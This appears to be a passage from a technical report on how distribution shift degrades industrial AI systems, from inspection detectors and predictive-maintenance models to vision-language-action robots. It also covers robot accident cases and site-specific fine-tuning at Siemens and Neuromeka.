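Pixel-level F1 also depends on the cut-off above which a detector calls a pixel defective, so it could fall because new lighting raised all the anomaly scores and the old cut-off no longer suited them. But a better cut-off would probably not have restored MSFlow's performance, because *SuperAD* (2025) reports that the model also lost 51% on a measure that averages over many cut-offs.

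Some lighting changes do little harm. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) breaks down by lighting condition the results of INP-Former, a detector that four of the five ranked competition entries built on. It reports image-level AUROC, the probability that a defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a good one (50% is chance). Under one changed condition, one version of the detector lost 1.7 points on this measure and 9.3 points on locating the defect within the image, while another version lost 5.1 and 4.3. Under overexposure, the image-level scores of both versions rose slightly. The individual figures are noisy because each product has only 4 to 12 good images per condition and each version comes from a single training run.

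### Changes of viewpoint and background

AeBAD-S, a benchmark of aero-engine blades, varies the viewpoint and background as well as the lighting. PatchCore scored 99.1% image-level AUROC on the original MVTec AD benchmark and 71.0% on AeBAD-S. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, cite both figures and warn that the gap reflects differences in products, defects and general difficulty as well as the change in conditions.

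Their own 2026 tests show that newer detectors have the same problem. VisA is a benchmark with no deliberate change between training and test conditions.

| Detector | VisA | AeBAD-S | MVTec AD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 94.3% | 64.1% | 68.7% |
| SubspaceAD | 98.1% | 73.6% | 70.9% |

In this table too, the shifted benchmarks may be harder in themselves. However, a correction computed from eight images of good products taken under the new conditions raised SubspaceAD's score to 88.1% on AeBAD-S and 85.8% on MVTec AD 2, and changed its VisA score by only 0.1 points. The correction should not have helped so much if the shifted benchmarks were merely harder, so a good part of the gap seems to come from the change in conditions.

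Benchmarks can also be cleaner than real production. The abstract of *ISP-AD*, a dataset of screen-printing defects partly from a factory floor, says that most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions, which makes methods look more widely usable than they are. Methods that do well on MVTec AD scored no higher than 56.96% AUROC on the defect dataset in *Kaputt* (2025), where the items and their poses vary a lot. That result partly reflects a shortage of good examples of each item, so it doesn't measure the effect of shift alone.

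### From recordings to bearings

Vieira and colleagues also ran their fixed-model comparison on real vibration recordings from several test rigs. The scores are AUROC values averaged over fault types.

| Test rig | Bearings absent from training | Other recordings of training bearings | Later parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paderborn | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| Case Western Reserve | 63% | 100% | 100% |
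| Ottawa | 87% | 90% | 100% |

The right-hand column resembles a random split of the data. The middle column tests the same bearings under a new operating condition or, at Ottawa, with a more severe fault. Only some of the Ottawa test recordings in that column came from training bearings, which may explain the small difference. At Paderborn, the score on new bearings is barely better than guessing, and the score from a split by operating condition is 33 points higher.

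In the Case Western Reserve experiment, each network trained on a single recording of each fault type and still recognised faults perfectly when the same bearings ran under other loads. Vieira and colleagues looked inside one of these networks and found that recordings of the same bearing produced nearly identical patterns. Other bearings with the same fault often produced different patterns, which means the network had largely learned to recognise individual bearings.

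A leaky test can also lead a developer to choose the wrong design. On the Paderborn data, feeding the network the envelope spectrum, a form of the signal that brings out the repeated knocks from a damaged surface, raised the score on new bearings from 54% to 77%. When the test set included repeated recordings of bearings the network had trained on, both versions scored about 99% or better, which hid the advantage. In a separate experiment on the Case Western Reserve data, a simpler model with hand-chosen features scored 85% on new bearings, compared with 75% for the best neural network.

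When set to catch 90% of outer-ring faults, the best network in the main Paderborn experiments also raised false alarms on 60% of the recordings without such a fault. More recordings of the same bearings would probably not have helped much. When Vieira and colleagues kept the number of training samples constant but spread them over more bearings, the scores on new bearings went up.

### A held-out machine is not a held-out site

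Vieira and colleagues recommend splitting the data to match the intended use, so a model that will monitor unseen machines should be tested on machines left out of training entirely. In *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance*, Poland, Ravi and Helian (2026) did this with 72 similar machines at nine facilities in Europe, the Middle East and the United States. Their model uses 30 days of data from 81 sensor channels on a machine to predict whether a confirmed fault will occur in the next 7, 14 or 30 days.

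They trained on 43 machines, used 14 to choose settings and tested on the other 15. For the 30-day forecast, the F1 score was 80% and the accuracy 82%. About 27% of the test windows preceded a fault, so a model that never predicted one would have been right 73% of the time. The model also beat all 18 alternatives they tried. These results are good evidence that the model works on new machines at those nine facilities.

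Testing a model on held-out machines from the nine facilities gives much weaker evidence about a tenth facility than about new machines at those nine, because all nine contributed machines to the training set. Suppose that normal vibration levels vary between sites with a standard deviation of 3 units, and between machines at one site with a standard deviation of 1. A model trained on several machines at a site can learn that site's usual level, so a new machine there typically differs from it by about 1 unit. A machine at a new site typically differs from the overall average by about √(3² + 1²), or 3.2 units. Testing on held-out machines at known sites measures only how well the model handles the smaller difference.

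Besides vibration levels, machines at a site share facility conditions, which the model also receives as data. A new facility could have values that were absent from the training data. The labels also depend on local practice. Poland and colleagues counted a fault as confirmed if at least two of three sources supported it: the operators' logs, the fault codes from the machine's controller, and the maintenance records. A plant that keeps sparse logs would have fewer confirmed faults even if its machines broke down just as often.

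Poland and colleagues state that their results don't establish how the model would perform at an unseen site. To measure this, they could train on eight of the nine facilities, test on the ninth, and repeat until each facility had been the test site once. They did not run this test, but they name it as a priority for future work. For a firm about to install the model somewhere new, the worst of the nine scores would matter as much as the average. Even a good result would cover only one organisation and one family of machines.

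The number of machines also limits how precise the results can be. The published 95% interval for the model's AUROC is very narrow, from 0.819 to 0.821. But the model makes a new prediction every hour, so consecutive 30-day windows share 719 of their 720 hours, and all the windows come from just 15 machines. Poland and colleagues caution that the interval does not describe how results would vary across machines or sites. The score for another 15 machines could easily fall well outside it.

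### When one line moves away from its own past

Drift at a single site can also be enough to make a model fail. Choi and colleagues measured its effect on virtual metrology (their kind of wafer prediction) in an etching process. They used two datasets, one of 899 wafers and one of 5,798. They ordered the wafers by time, trained on the first 25%, used the next 5% to choose settings, and tested on the following 10% and then on the last 60%.

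They report R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average of the test period. A perfect model scores 1, the constant guess scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. They trained a linear model once and did not update it. On the smaller dataset, it scored 0.13 in the first test period and −0.60 on the last 60% of wafers, and its typical error grew more than sevenfold. On the larger dataset, it was already worse than the constant guess in the first test period, scoring −0.48, and later scored −0.61.

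The team's method, GRAPE, keeps a fixed linear model and adds corrections that it updates after every wafer. On the last 60% of wafers, its R² was 0.96 on the smaller dataset and 0.21 on the larger one. On the smaller dataset, GRAPE's typical error was slightly larger in the last period than in the first test period (0.21 against 0.16), yet its R² rose from 0.19 to 0.96 because the measured values had become more than five times as spread out. The wider spread apparently came from an abrupt jump in the values' level, so a model could score very well just by following the jump.

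Most of the benefit seems to come from this kind of adjustment. One part of GRAPE keeps running averages of its recent errors, both overall and for each machine and chamber, and adds them to the next prediction. Without this part, R² on the smaller dataset fell to −0.44. The team did not compare GRAPE with simply predicting the average of the last few measured wafers, so it is unclear how much the sensor data added after the jump.

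The updating methods received the true measurement of each wafer before predicting the next, which few factories could supply. With fewer measurements, GRAPE would detect a jump later and have less data for each chamber. On the larger dataset, where the values changed more gradually, GRAPE reached an R² of only 0.21 even with a true measurement after every wafer.

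## Distribution shift in factory robots

A robot's mistakes affect its later inputs, whereas an error in assessing one silicon wafer doesn't change the next wafer. If a robot arm stops a centimetre too far to the left, its next camera image shows the gripper in the wrong place, and its next movement has to start from there. A robot can therefore cause its own distribution shift, even at a site that matches its training conditions.

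### How small errors build up

VLA models learn mostly by imitating people's recorded movements. Skilled operators seldom make mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that after one mistake, a robot may face observations completely unlike those in the demonstrations, and its errors compound. For example, a bag-packing robot might grip a bag slightly too low, so that the bag hangs at an angle no operator ever produced.

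Even without this effect, long tasks require very high accuracy at each step. If a model chooses the right movement at 99.9% of steps and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 500 steps without an error is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. At 20 steps a second, 500 steps take only 25 seconds. Some errors do no harm, so the success rate may be higher than 61%.

In this example, a 500-step run contains an average of 0.5 errors if the errors are independent. If the first error takes the robot somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step is wrong too, the average rises to about 107 wrong steps. Doubling the length of the task doubles the average for independent errors to 1, but more than triples the average for the robot that never recovers, to about 368.

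Ross and Bagnell proved a general version of this in 2010. Let H be the number of steps, and let ε be the probability that the model's action differs from the expert's in a situation the expert would reach. If a wrong step costs at most 1, the expected extra cost of using the model instead of the expert is, up to a constant factor, at most

min(H, εH²)

The limit contains H² because a first mistake can happen at any of the H steps and can spoil up to H steps. With 500 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, εH² is 250, so the robot that never recovers is within the limit. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to being unable to recover from mistakes. It also constructs tasks in which errors are forced to compound and even corrective demonstrations from an expert can't improve on plain imitation.

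Errors often build up less in ordinary tasks, because an arm that is 2 mm off can usually correct itself at the next step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) cites a 2024 result that a longer task may not worsen performance at all if training minimises log-loss, the usual measure for text models. But it considers both that result's setting and Ross and Bagnell's a poor fit for control. One likely reason is that a text model can pick exactly the same word as the expert, whereas an arm's command is a set of continuous numbers that almost never match the person's exactly. Almost every step is therefore slightly wrong, and the outcome depends on whether the deviations grow or shrink.

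### Eleven changes to a simulated robot

Moving a model to a new site adds external distribution shift, even if the task stays the same. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing only the robot and its set-up. They used LIBERO, a standard set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, such as placing a bowl on a plate. They made eleven kinds of change, each at five levels of severity, and tested nine models in 881,500 attempts without giving the models any information about the changes.

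With the robot unaltered, 93.2% of attempts succeeded. At levels 1 to 5, the rate fell to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9%. These figures cover eight of the nine models, because the other one could attempt only one of the four groups of tasks. Only the loss at level 1 was within the 5% margin that Cui and colleagues had chosen as harmless.

The table shows success rates averaged over the eight models and all five levels.

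| Change | Mildest to harshest | Visible to a camera? | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera moved around the table | 5° to 50°, and up to 1.6 times nearer or farther | Yes | 51% |
| Fixed camera twisted on its mount | 2° to 25° | Yes | 61% |
| Control rate (20 commands a second in training) | 5 to 100 a second | No | 63% |
| Robot base moved and turned | 1 cm and 2° to 15 cm and 25° | Yes | 66% |
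| Camera-to-arm calibration | Commands rotated by 2° to 25° | No | 68% |
| Fixed camera's field of view | 2° to 18° wider or narrower | Yes | 74% |
| Wrist camera twisted and shifted | 1° and 2 mm to 15° and 30 mm | Yes | 77% |
| Table raised or lowered | 1 to 10 cm | Yes | 77% |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 5% to 25% | Only close up | 84% |
| Gain (strength of each movement) | 5% to 50% too strong or too weak | No | 88% |
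| Noise in the arm's reported position | 2 to 50 mm, 0.5° to 8° | No | 92% |

The order of the rows depends partly on the ranges Cui and colleagues chose. A 50° camera move and a 10 cm change in table height are not equivalent, so the ranking doesn't prove that camera position matters more than table height. The control rate also distorts the trend across levels, because its harshest setting, 5 commands a second, is at level 4. Only 15.3% of attempts succeeded at that setting. Without the control-rate row, the average at level 4 would be about 64%.

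Averages also hide abrupt failures. X-VLA had the best score on the unaltered robot, 97.6%, but averaged 71.0% under the changes and ranked sixth of eight. Moving the camera by 5° and changing its distance by 5% cut X-VLA's success on one group of tasks from 97.8% to 37.6%, but had almost no effect on another group (98.4% to 98.2%). π0.5, the model that Siemens adapted for its packing robot, had the best average, 84.6%.

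Cui and colleagues checked whether the changes had made the tasks impossible, since low scores would then be unfair. They replayed human demonstrations with the calibration fault exactly cancelled out, and these succeeded about as often as replays on the unaltered robot. They also checked whether the objects were still in view after the cameras were moved. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, had its score fall to 23% on one group of tasks at level 4 of the camera move, although the necessary objects were in view in every attempt.

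At levels 3 to 5, all eight models did worse on the group with the longest tasks than they averaged on the other groups, as expected if errors compound. However, some models were worse at the long tasks even before the robot was altered. NORA's success rate on them was 23 points below its average on the other groups before the changes and 18 points below at level 3, so the changes did not widen its gap. OpenVLA-OFT is better evidence of compounding error because it did equally well on long and short tasks before the changes, but 7 points worse on long ones at level 3. The gap also widened by roughly 4 to 5 points for four other models. The long tasks also differ from the short ones in content, so length may not be the only cause.

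### Hardware changes that a camera cannot see

Cui and colleagues call a change observable if it alters at least one image while the arm and objects stay in the same positions, and latent if it alters no image until the arm moves. The distinction matters because developers often train robot models on varied images to make them more robust.

OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT, but its developers trained it further on a benchmark with deliberate variations, including moved cameras.

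| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera moved | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Fixed camera twisted | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Field of view | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Wrist camera | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Robot base moved | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Calibration | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Control rate | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| Gain | 91.0% | 91.1% |

Training on varied images teaches a model to give the same command for different images of the same scene. A calibration fault changes which command is correct for a given image. This is a concept shift, and the model can't learn the new relationship from more images paired with the original commands.

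But whether a change is visible doesn't fully explain the results in the table. Changes to the wrist camera and the robot base are visible, yet OFT-Plus gained almost nothing on either, and its training had not varied the wrist camera. The safer conclusion is that the training helped with the kinds of change it included, and that varying the images can't include invisible changes.

A model can sometimes correct an invisible fault once the arm starts moving. Most of the models command a displacement, such as "5 cm forward". X-VLA commands a position to reach, and its success under the calibration faults was 96.8%, barely below normal. If the target is 10 cm away and the arm moves 10 cm in a direction 25° wrong, it ends up 4.3 cm from the target. A second move with the same fault reduces the gap to 1.9 cm, and a third reduces it to 0.8 cm. Cui and colleagues suggest that this kind of repeated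 correction explains X-VLA's result, though X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data. Commanding positions did not protect it from moved cameras, and it was the only model clearly harmed by noise in the arm's reported position.

The control rate causes a different problem. At 20 commands a second, the arm covers only about 17% of each requested displacement before the next command arrives, so the models learned to request large displacements. At 5 commands a second, the arm covers about 64%, so it overshoots. When Cui and colleagues replayed one sequence of eight commands at both rates, the gripper travelled 4.8 cm at 20 commands a second and 17.4 cm at 5.

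Slower control also delays correction. OpenVLA-OFT issues eight commands each time it reads the camera images, which takes 0.4 seconds at the normal rate and 1.6 seconds at 5 commands a second. At the slower rate, it kept only 10% of its usual success. Allowing four times as long for the task raised this to 21%, while restoring the usual 0.4 seconds between readings raised it to 80%. Cui and colleagues had predicted that changes in control rate would do little harm. An integrator who swaps one controller for another could easily assume the same.

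The good result for position noise is only partly reassuring, because two of the models don't use the reported position at all and the arm's controller still had the true values. On a real arm, a faulty position sensor would affect both the reported position and the controller's estimate. When Cui and colleagues added 2 cm of noise to both, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 47%, from 96% with the same noise only in the reported position.

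### Camera and robot changes in IndustrialVLA-Bench

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six released robot models, including π0.5, on another set of LIBERO variations. "Industrial" refers to the companies that release such models, and the tasks are again simulated tabletop work.

The six models scored between 96.5% and 98.1% on the unaltered tasks. They averaged 95.4% under lighting changes, but 58.3% under camera changes and 60.4% under robot changes. Only three of the six evaluations fully met the team's standard for reproducing the official procedure. Those three show the same pattern, with averages of about 95% for lighting changes, 60% for camera changes and 62% for robot changes.

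Lighting had only a small effect here, although it was a serious problem for several of the inspection detectors. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because new lighting changes how objects look, while a moved camera changes the relationship between a position in the image and a position on the table. A robot needs that relationship to reach anything. Simulated lighting may also be less severe than glare from a real transparent bag.

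The model with the highest ordinary score, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, succeeded in only 40.2% of attempts with changed cameras. GR00T N1.7 was weakest under robot changes, at 38.4%. The models were also sensitive to wording. When Wang and colleagues rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, success ranged from 51.2% to 82.2%. Staff at two plants may well describe the same job differently.

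This benchmark only partly confirms LIBERO-RIG because the two share a simulator, a family of tasks and some models. "Robot changes" is also a broad label. According to Cui and colleagues, earlier benchmarks of this type change the arm's starting position but not its calibration, gain or control rate.

### Moving the camera on real robots

Real robot arms show the same weakness. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught a Franka arm five household tasks, such as wiping a table, using demonstrations recorded from five camera positions. They then rotated three of the cameras around the robot's base by up to 15°. Each figure in the table is out of 300 attempts, 20 for each combination of task and camera.

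| Model | Original position | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 190 | 160 | 118 | 48 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 194 | 156 | 107 | 44 |

With a 15° rotation, each model thus succeeded only about a quarter as often. In one task, standing a basket upright, GR00T N1.7 went from 57 successes out of 60 to none. Li and colleagues also built versions of both models that estimate the camera's position from the image. These did better at 15°, with 88 and 99 successes out of 300, but still failed in about two-thirds of attempts.

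Training on several views does not guarantee good results from a new one. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, recorded 70 demonstrations for each of three tasks, with three cameras filming at once. A version of π0.5 trained in the usual way succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts from those three positions and in 48 of 90 from three new ones. The losses were uneven:

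| Task | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a laptop lid | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Putting a battery in a box | 25 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Taking headphones off a stand | 25 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

A laptop lid is large, and its hinge guides the movement. The headphones have a thin band that the gripper must meet at the right angle, and the new camera views hid part of the band. From the highest camera position, the robot failed all ten attempts at the headphones task. Ten attempts is a small sample, however. A robot with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten in about one of every 18 such tests.

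Huang and colleagues then changed the training so that two views of the same moment had to produce the same movement. This raised the total from new positions to 67 of 90, while the total from familiar positions was 79 of 90. The training included no demonstrations from the new positions, so the gain is evidence that data from other set-ups can help. In simulation, however, when Huang and colleagues restricted the range of views used in training, the method did worse than ordinary training at an untested camera height.

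These tests probably exaggerate the danger for a robot with several cameras. Huang and colleagues hid the wrist camera's image to isolate the effect of the fixed camera, and Li and colleagues' models used a single image. In LIBERO-RIG, π0 also had a wrist camera, and it still succeeded in 65% of attempts on one group of tasks when the fixed camera was moved 20°. The wrist camera, whose mounting had not changed, may have helped, although the simulated tasks differ from the real ones in many other ways.

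### What the simulations leave open

Nothing in LIBERO moves unless the robot moves it, so a slow arm may run out of time but won't miss a box on a moving conveyor. LIBERO also simplifies contact, and its tasks don't include the soft, transparent packaging that the Siemens robot had to handle. A simulated run ends after one task, while a factory robot has to keep working as its parts wear and heat up.

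LIBERO-RIG changes one condition at a time, but a new site may change all of them at once. At level 1, the average change left success at 98.1% of its original rate. If eleven such changes occurred together and their effects multiplied, success would fall from 93.2% to about 75%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because errors can cancel out or make each other worse. Cui and colleagues don't claim that their mild levels match the drift of real equipment, so an operator can't tell from the benchmark which level a plant is at.

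How much a real site affects a factory robot therefore remains uncertain. The camera tests on real arms support the direction of the simulated results, but they used household objects in controlled settings. Neither the tests nor the simulations measured calibration, gain and control-rate faults on a working production line.

### Task failures and danger to people

Whether a robot injures someone depends on where people are, how fast and hard it moves, and whether something stops it in time. A drop in task success does not measure that danger. A robot can complete every task and still crush a person who steps into its path, while a failure such as leaving a bag half out of its box may hurt nobody. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against treating their scores as a safety certificate.

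The same fault can sometimes cause both problems. In the control-rate example, the gripper travelled almost 13 cm farther than it would have at the normal rate, which could bring it to a place where a worker would not expect it. Its speed was about the same, so the added danger came from where the arm went. The benchmark would record only whether the task succeeded.

Accident records contain little evidence about learned models. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. VLA models did not exist yet, so these accidents show that robots also injure people without them, but not whether the new models will raise or lower the risk.

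In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, pressed a worker against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check the machine. Early reports, such as The Korea Times (2023), cited police as saying that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified him as a box, and people sometimes describe the death this way.

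Police gave a different account two days after the death. Kang Jin-gi, who headed investigations at the local station, said that the machine "wasn't an advanced, artificial intelligence-powered robot" and simply moved boxes onto pallets, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). An unnamed police official said that security video showed the man near the robot with a box in his hands, and that the box had probably triggered the robot. The official rejected the idea that the robot had mistaken a human for a box. If this account is right, the sensor correctly detected a box, and the robot moved even though a person was holding the box.

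The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023) reports that early evidence pointed towards human error, but police were still examining whether the machine was defective or poorly designed. The statements establish how the worker died and what kind of machine killed him, but not the complete cause, and they don't support calling the death a failure of a learned vision model.

A safety sensor can work as designed and still leave a person unprotected. *Fatality Narrative* (Washington State Department of Labor and Industries, 2018) describes a driverless forklift at a US water-bottling company that stopped in December 2015 because its sensor had detected an obstacle. Investigators believe that a worker reached under the raised forks to remove a strip of plastic wrap, and that he was probably outside the sensor's field. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed work and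 its forks came down on him. The manual required an emergency stop before anyone removed an obstacle. Other employees said that loose plastic often set off the alarms, so clearing it may have become routine.

In September 2026, a worker died after an accident involving a robot that recognises products at another food plant in Goseong. Police suspect that a colleague restarted the robot after an inspection, wrongly believing the man had come out, according to 서울신문's *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026). In *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사* (이, 2026), the company said that staff had stopped the machine because of a problem during testing and restarted it without noticing that he was still inside. Police and the labour ministry were still investigating at the end of September. Neither account attributes the accident to the robot's recognition of products.

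The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a US worker who adjusted a sensor in a robot cell in 2018 and had the operator restart the equipment. The worker watched two cycles without incident, entered one robot's area during the third and died when the robot came down. In all four fatal cases, the worker was near the machine to check it, adjust it or clear a fault, rather than to do ordinary production work. Four cases aren't a representative sample, but installing a robot controlled by a learned model requires a lot of this work, such as moving cameras, resetting objects and watching trial runs. The people doing it need protective stops that work even when the model's commands are wrong.

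## Training a model for one site

Much of the work people do close to a newly installed robot is data collection. According to the third premise, this data closes most of the gap between a model's performance in its training conditions and its performance at the site.

### What counts as site-specific training

Site-specific training changes a model's learned numbers. Installers also adapt systems in cheaper ways that are easy to confuse with it.

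| Adjustment | What changes | What the site has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Setting parameters | Values an engineer types in, such as a temperature limit | Knowledge of the equipment |
| Recalibrating a threshold | The score at which the system raises an alarm | Some parts known to be good or bad |
| Adapting without labels | Averages and similar statistics inside the model | Unlabelled images or readings |
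| Site-specific training | The model's learned numbers | Labelled examples or demonstrations |
| Learning in production | The learned numbers, again and again during operation | A steady supply of feedback |

Setting parameters can be a large job. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for the cooling plants of large buildings. For each building, it needs a list of the sensors, the settings it may change and the limits it must respect. The limits alone came to 59 rules for the settings and 24 for the resulting conditions, such as temperatures and flows. The building managers had never had to write such rules down, and some of the rules contradicted each other.

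Changing the cut-off score helps only if the model still scores defective parts higher than good ones. Suppose an inspection model gives good parts scores from 0 to 4 and defective parts scores from 6 to 10, with the cut-off at 5. If brighter light at the site adds 3 to every score, a cut-off of 8 separates them correctly again. But if some good parts now score as high as some defective ones, no cut-off can separate them, and the model or its input has to change.

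Luo and colleagues' controller also learned in production, retraining every day on all the data collected so far. A test result from Monday therefore applied to a model that had been replaced by Tuesday. In ordinary site-specific training, the model's parameters stay fixed between training runs.

### The training loop

The work starts with collecting data at the site, preferably after the integrator has fixed the cameras and lights in their final positions. People then label the data or, for a robot, demonstrate the task by controlling the arms remotely. Next, engineers fine-tune the model, either by adjusting all of its learned numbers or by using LoRA, which freezes those numbers and trains small additions to them. LoRA needs much less computer memory, so the Siemens team could run it on the industrial PC in the robot cell.

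The team then tests the new model at the site, sorts the failures by cause and collects more data on the situations where it fails. Ordinary operation produces few examples of these situations. If a bag lands in an awkward position in 2% of attempts, another 500 ordinary demonstrations will include only about ten such cases. Someone who deliberately places the bag that way can record fifty in about an hour.

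For robots, this still leaves the problem of compounding error, because ordinary demonstrations don't cover the situations that a robot reaches through its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* introduced a method for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a first model on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the model control the robot, and record the situations it gets into.
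3. Have a person supply the right action for those situations.
4. Add the corrections to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

It's hard to tell from a recorded image exactly how a robot arm should move next, so in one common training method, a person watches the robot and takes over the controls when it goes wrong.

The benefit depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. Let H be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the model's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if an expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost of using the model instead of the expert is then at most roughly

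u · ε · H

With 500 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and mistakes that take five steps to repair, the limit uεH is 2.5, compared with 250 for plain imitation, where the limit is εH². If a mistake can't be repaired, as when a bag falls on the floor, u can be as large as 500 and the limit is 250 again.

### Ten hours of demonstrations at Siemens

The bag-packing project in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* followed this loop closely. In the laboratory, the Siemens team had looked for movements that operators could demonstrate consistently. A person packing by hand shakes the bag to settle its contents, then curls it to fit the space. Operators found both movements hard to perform through the remote controls. Shaking also didn't suit the model, which has no memory of earlier moments and so can't count previous shakes.

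The team settled on a simpler routine. One arm grips an empty part of the bag, lifts the bag so that gravity settles the contents, and puts it in the box. The other arm pushes in anything that sticks out and presses the bag flat.

On the factory floor, the team began with an easier version of the task.

| Stage | Episodes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 693 | Few bags in the bin, all within easy reach, contents settled on one side |
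| Round 2 | 199 | As in round 1, but the robot had to move some bags before it could grip them safely |
| Round 3 | 1,401 | Dense piles of fully scrambled bags, as in production |
| Recovery, between rounds | 242 | Failed grasps, several bags picked up at once, poor placement |

Every episode was checked by hand, and the team discarded the faulty ones, which made up less than 5% of the data. The requirement of 70% success between rounds stopped the team from collecting data for a hard task while the robot was still failing at an easy one. Meeting this requirement did little to predict the final result, because the model passed each time under easier conditions than the ones that followed.

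For the final trials, the team filled a bin with 30 bags and gave the robot a minute for each attempt. In the two trials without simplifying conditions, 65% of the failures involved contents left on top of the product, 23% involved more than one bag, 15% involved incomplete insertion, and 15% involved a poor grasp. Some failures involved more than one of these problems.

The team published no overall success rate, but its failure figures put an upper limit on it. In the last trial, two kinds of error each occurred in 7.7% of failed attempts. With at most 30 attempts, only 1 in 13 or 2 in 26 gives that percentage, so either 13 or 26 attempts failed. The success rate was therefore at most 57% with 13 failures or 13% with 26, both below the 70% that the model had needed to pass the earlier rounds.

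Unlike in DAgger, operators collected the recovery data by steering the robot into a failed state themselves and then demonstrating how to get out of it. The team notes that these staged failures may not match the ones the model produces, and recommends letting the model run until it fails and then having a person take over.

In a large share of the failures, the cameras had a poor view of the objects that mattered, which better recovery data alone would not have fixed. A small part hidden under the instruction manual can look the same on camera as a missing part, but the two cases need different movements. The team suggests using the camera on the second arm's wrist for an additional view.

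### Forty minutes of data at Neuromeka

Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, used much less data for a job that demands more precision. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), Kim, Nguyen and colleagues describe how they automated one station on the company's electric-motor line in Pohang. The robot places a motor core in a holder, pushes three cables into holes in the motor's circuit board and solders them. The gap between cable and hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm, and the holes and the bend of the cables vary from motor to motor.

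A conventional program runs the station. It sets the order of the steps and plays back fixed movements wherever nothing varies. It uses a learned skill for only three jobs: lining up the gripper with a motor, inserting a cable and bringing the soldering iron to the joint.

Each skill receives a simplified view of the scene. For gripping, software blacks out everything except the chosen motor. For insertion and soldering, a separate small model finds the holes, and the skill receives their positions and a close-up of the target hole. The close-up looks much the same for all three holes, so one skill works for all of them.

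| Part of the system | Training data from the real cell | Of which DAgger corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Gripping the motor | 8 min 11 s | none |
| Inserting a cable | 19 min 34 s | 16 s |
| Bringing the iron to the joint | 3 min 57 s | 38 s |
| Finding the holes | 9 min 7 s | none |

Kim and colleagues describe this as less than 20 minutes per task. The total is about 41 minutes, and cable insertion uses almost 29 minutes because it also depends on the hole finder. These amounts are still much less than ten hours.

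The corrections came from 19 episodes. Some covered motor positions missing from the first demonstrations. In others, people recorded the cable staying in the hole, because the skill sometimes failed to detect that it had finished the job.

The robot ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting three stoppages. A solder jam caused one, and the other two happened because the operator had forgotten to load cables. The robot made 108 motors at an average of 159 seconds each, compared with 141 seconds for experienced workers. It succeeded in 322 of its 324 insertion-and-soldering operations.

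In their abstract, Kim and colleagues present the resulting 99.4% as a pass rate in product-level tests, but it is the rate per cable. A motor needs three good joints. Both failures involved black cables, and each motor has only one black cable, so two different motors must have failed. That leaves 106 good motors out of 108, or 98.1%. If errors were independent, the figure would be almost the same, since 0.994 cubed is about 0.982. At one motor every 159 seconds, an eight-hour shift would produce about 181 motors, and three or four of them would need repair. Each repair took about 47 seconds.

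The 322 successes also include some second attempts. In about 0.9% of operations, or roughly three, the robot failed to insert a cable in time, threw it away and tried again with another. Counting this way is reasonable in a factory, where the finished joint is what matters, but the learned skill alone was slightly less reliable than the whole station.

Both failures happened the same way. The cable tip caught on the edge of a hole, bent, and then snapped in hard enough to make the arm vibrate. During the vibration, the cable was briefly all the way in. The skill reported success, the program stopped pushing, and the cable slid partly out again. After the run, Kim and colleagues changed the program so that the success signal has to last half a second, which did not require retraining anything.

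### Why the outcomes differed

The two projects aren't a controlled comparison because they differ in both the objects handled and the time spent. A motor core is rigid, while a transparent bag with loose contents can take almost any shape. Siemens had two weeks on site, whereas Kim and colleagues report more than a year of development and on-site integration. They spent part of that time on methods that failed, including reinforcement learning on the real robot, which repeatedly damaged soldering-iron and cable tips. The 41 minutes of data include almost none of this work.

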